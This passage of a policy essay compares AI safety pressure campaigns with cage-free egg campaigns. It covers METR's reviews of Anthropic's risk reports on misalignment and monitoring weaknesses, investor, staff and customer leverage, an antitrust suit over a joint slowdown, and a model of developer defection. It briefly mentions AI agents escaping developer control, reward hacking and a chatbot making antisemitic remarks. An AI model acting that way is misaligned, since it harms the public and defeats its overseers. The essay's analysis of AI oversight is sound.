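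Permanent access for outside evaluators is probably the closest equivalent to a cage-free pledge. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of these evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Campaigners could therefore begin by asking OpenAI, Google and Meta for something a rival has already promised, as the Humane League used to do in its emails to food companies.

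#### Who would approve the tests?

Johnston's solution came from the broiler campaigns. When advocates first asked for healthier breeds, nobody knew which ones were best, so some companies promised to use whichever breeds the certifier G.A.P. approved after the University of Guelph finished its research. Johnston wanted a similar body for AI that the public trusted and that had few conflicts of interest. Groups such as Apollo Research would design tests for dangerous models, the new body would approve or reject the tests, and a developer could promise to run the approved ones and publish the results. He thought a developer would be reluctant to commit permanently to one testing group. Campaigners might object too, because the group's standards could later slip.

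The idea would let campaigners ask for something specific before the science is ready. But most signatories of the broiler standard failed to meet its breed requirement, and some had signed before they knew what it would involve. A company that promises to pass tests nobody has written also cannot put a limit on what the promise will cost, which was Johnston's own worry about AI.

No such body exists yet. Cotra thinks the field isn't ready even to discuss common standards, because it still lacks basics such as a shared understanding of how large the risk is and what each company does about it.

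### What can an outside reviewer check?

An egg auditor can walk into a barn and see whether it has cages, and nobody disputes what a cage is. The auditor may still get other things wrong, and some hotels can't tell from their own records which eggs were cage-free.

A reviewer of an AI developer has to judge an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Nearly all of them are judgements about how likely or how harmful something is. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Anthropic supports this with four further claims, including that its training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such a flaw.

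In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

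Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. They call the review fairly lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models could not yet automate research and development in any field. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence, but it agreed because of its own later tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field.

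By November METR had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This may be true, but it means that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

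SE Gyges argues that METR is poorly placed to audit Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges writes that such ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for accountants, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges is clearly right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic, which is the main difference between evaluators and the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared them. The worry that METR would be too friendly is less consistent with its record, because it has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

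METR came closer to auditing the whole industry in early 2026, when it assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published the results together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A shared assessment lets campaigners compare companies, as animal groups do in their rankings. But this one was a voluntary pilot. Cotra also doubts that anyone can yet properly verify developers' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators.

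This makes accountability campaigns harder to run against AI developers. A grocer that still sells eggs from caged hens in 2026 has plainly missed its target. But if METR finds a developer's evidence weak, the developer may not have broken any promise, and its models may well be safe.

### Who has influence over a company that makes the product?

Food companies buy their eggs from farmers, so McDonald's could demand cage-free eggs and leave the farmers to build the barns, without losing anything essential to its business. An AI developer is closer to the egg farmer. Its models are what it sells, so demands to change how it builds them affect its core business. This is more like asking KFC to change its chicken, and the broiler campaigns went worse where chicken was the main product.

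A campaign modeled more closely on the egg campaigns would target the businesses that buy AI. Campaigners could ask banks, hospitals and software companies to buy only from developers that let in outside evaluators. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggested that protesters might tell businesses not to sign contracts with a developer that refuses a cheap and effective safeguard. Karnofsky thought something like this could work. The students who persuaded universities to cut ties with Russell Athletic put the same kind of pressure on a manufacturer.

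A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems would suffer directly if the agent misbehaved. This gives it a motive to demand safety that egg buyers such as McDonald's lacked, because the cages harmed the hens and not the company. But the bank's concern for its own systems will not necessarily lead it to pay more to prevent a catastrophe that would fall on everyone. It may also have few good alternatives to the leading models.

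Harris suggested that large companies with many products might be easier targets than specialists. Harris's research on the anti-abortion movement had found that boycotting everything one company sells may work better than boycotting one type of product from every company. By this reasoning, Microsoft would be more vulnerable over its chatbot than OpenAI, because angry customers could also stop buying Microsoft's other products. The evidence comes from a very different industry, so it only justifies trying the tactic.

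Investors may soon matter more. One person who replied to Harris was already trying to organise investors to press AI developers and chipmakers about safety. By late October 2026 Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the American public. Once the shares trade, advocates could buy some and propose resolutions, as the Humane Society did at McDonald's. Such resolutions usually lose, but a large minority vote can still embarrass a company.

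#### Staff

Karnofsky expects pressure from employees to matter more than protests outside the office, since AI companies are bigger than most food companies and better prepared to ignore protesters. Developers compete fiercely for a small number of skilled people, so press coverage that makes staff uneasy about their employer could push the company to improve.

Wiblin objected that xAI had released a model that called itself Hitler and made antisemitic remarks, yet the company was still operating and apparently still hiring. Karnofsky offered a modest defence: some food companies also ignored campaigners, and xAI did at least have a safety policy. His own account of the race also shows that competition for staff can work against safety. If some of the best researchers want to be at the frontier, a developer that slows down may lose them to one that doesn't.

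Another reply to Harris pointed out that if AI could kill everyone, the people building it would protect their own lives and families by being careful. Food executives had no such reason to help hens. This self-interest should make some demands easier to win, but only from people who believe the danger is real, and Karnofsky argues that many in the industry don't.

### Could campaigns punish the most open companies?

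Attacks on the more open developers could teach them to say less, as Johnston warned when he criticised ControlAI's advertisements. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* compares this to a familiar problem in AI, where a system trained to get a high score gets one without doing what its designers wanted. A campaign can likewise reward companies for appearing to improve when they haven't. Johnston thought campaigners should treat their dealings with a company as a repeated game, cooperating when it moves towards safety and using pressure when it doesn't.

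One critic answered that AI leaders would almost certainly not go quiet, because they want to control the public discussion and others would take over if one stopped talking. The critic also cited evidence from climate and animal campaigns that radical groups make moderate demands look more reasonable. Johnston accepted that radical groups can have this effect for a cause as a whole, but saw no sign that attacking a particular reform makes that reform more likely.

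Events since then partly support both. Criticism has not silenced the most open developers. AI leaders have kept talking about catastrophe, and when Calvin published his criticism of Anthropic in October 2026, Amodei replied at length, admitted some mistakes, and wrote that companies of Anthropic's size ought to face harsh criticism almost every day.

It may still have affected what they promise. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework in February 2026 only because the framework contained a specific requirement. METR could find the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had agreed to show it the report. A developer that publishes vague policies and lets no outside reviewers in avoids both embarrassments. Amodei defends dropping Anthropic's promise to pause as necessary for flexibility, and a company that wants flexibility has good reason to avoid precise promises.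 Campaigners can counter this by pressing the developers that disclose least harder, much as egg campaigners turned to Wendy's after its competitors had pledged.

### Can developers lawfully slow down together?

If slowing down alone helps a developer's rivals, the obvious answer is for all developers to slow down at once. Amodei called for this in an essay on September 12, 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

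Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the public statements amounted to an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, which would make subscriptions worth less. Their lead lawyer also called private deals between self-interested companies a dangerous way to manage AI safety. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

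Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in his essay he asked the American government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation, so federal help looks unlikely for now.

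Egg campaigners mostly avoided this difficulty by asking each company separately. Each company announced its own policy, so competitors could adopt the same standard without negotiating it among themselves. An AI campaign could do the same, and would probably be safest asking for evaluators, filters or published reports, since none of these requires competitors to agree on how fast to improve their products. A joint slowdown would be much riskier, and slowing down is also the measure a developer has least reason to take alone.

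### Does one defector undo the gain?

When one restaurant chain goes cage-free, its hens benefit even if no other chain follows. Ulrik Horn argues in *I'm skeptical that corporate AI safety commitments work like @Holden Karnofsky suggests* that AI is different, because a single developer that lacks safeguards, perhaps for only a few months, could undo most or all of the progress. Campaigners might therefore have to win over every company and keep them all committed forever.

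Whether Horn is right depends on how the risks combine. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and safeguards cut a developer's risk to 1%. Without safeguards, the chance that all five avoid a catastrophe is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the total risk is 41%. If the riskiest developer alone determines the outcome, the total risk equals that developer's risk.

| Developers with safeguards | Risks are independent | The worst developer sets the risk |
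|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 10% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1% |

If the risks are independent, compliance by the first four developers lowers the total risk by more than 27 percentage points, about three quarters of the possible reduction. Compliance by the fifth would lower it more than compliance by any of the others did, but its refusal doesn't undo their reductions. In the other case, Horn is entirely right, and nothing improves until the fifth developer complies.

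Real dangers include both kinds. The chance that a developer's own AI agents escape its control is probably closer to the independent case, because each company trains and monitors its own models. Deliberate misuse is closer to the worst case because, as Wiblin pointed out, someone who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. This is awkward for campaigners, because filters against such requests are among the easiest safeguards to ask for and test. The filters would still delay such misuse if the developers with the most capable models adopted them first and the holdouts were some way behind.

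Horn's worry about a brief lapse also depends on when the lapse happens. If a developer's 10% risk is spread evenly over five years, going three months without safeguards adds less than half a percentage point. If nearly all the risk comes in the three months after a model first gains a new ability, a lapse during those months adds about nine points.

The example also assumes that all developers are equally dangerous, but the most careful are probably the most willing to sign. Suppose instead that four developers each carry a 5% risk, a reckless fifth carries 30%, and safeguards cut each one's risk by nine tenths. The combined risk starts at 43%. Winning over the four careful developers lowers it to 31%, while winning over only the reckless one lowers it to 21%. Counting signatures would therefore be even more misleading than it was for eggs, where Walmart counted as one company despite its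 size.

Karnofsky also replies that the safer companies could help contain the others. If the safer ones hold most of the computing power and money, their AI systems could detect and block a dangerous one, much as the police usually keep crime in check despite following more rules than criminals do. In the example with equal risks, if the four safer developers could halve the danger from the fifth, the total risk would fall from 13.5% to 8.7%. He admits that this works only if the more responsible companies are ahead. The argument also assumes that attack is not much easier than defence, and he and Wiblin agree that biological weapons are the most worrying exception. Horn accepts that covering 60% of the industry during a critical period might reduce the risk significantly.

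The conditions that helped the egg campaigns compare as follows:

| Condition | AI developers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A few large companies matter most | Met | About a dozen have published frameworks, including nearly all the leading Western developers |
| A company can estimate the cost of agreeing | Partly met | It can for filters, reports and monitoring, but not for slowing down in a race |
| Each pledge makes the next one easier | Partly met | Rivals can copy cheap safeguards, but gain when a competitor slows down |
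| Campaigners can ask for one simple thing | Partly met | Permanent access for outside evaluators comes closest |
| A trusted body sets the standard | Not met | METR reviews companies, but the field has no agreed standard |
| Outsiders can see whether a company complied | Partly met | They can see reports and test filters, but must take most claims about risk on trust |
| The target buys the product from someone else | Not met | Developers make it themselves; campaigns aimed at their business customers are largely untried |
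| Companies that do better get less criticism | Partly met | Open companies give critics more to work with |
| Companies can reach the same standard lawfully | Partly met | Separate pledges carry little risk, but talk of a joint slowdown led to a lawsuit |
| One company's pledge does good by itself | Partly met | It does where risks are independent, but not where the weakest safeguards decide the outcome |
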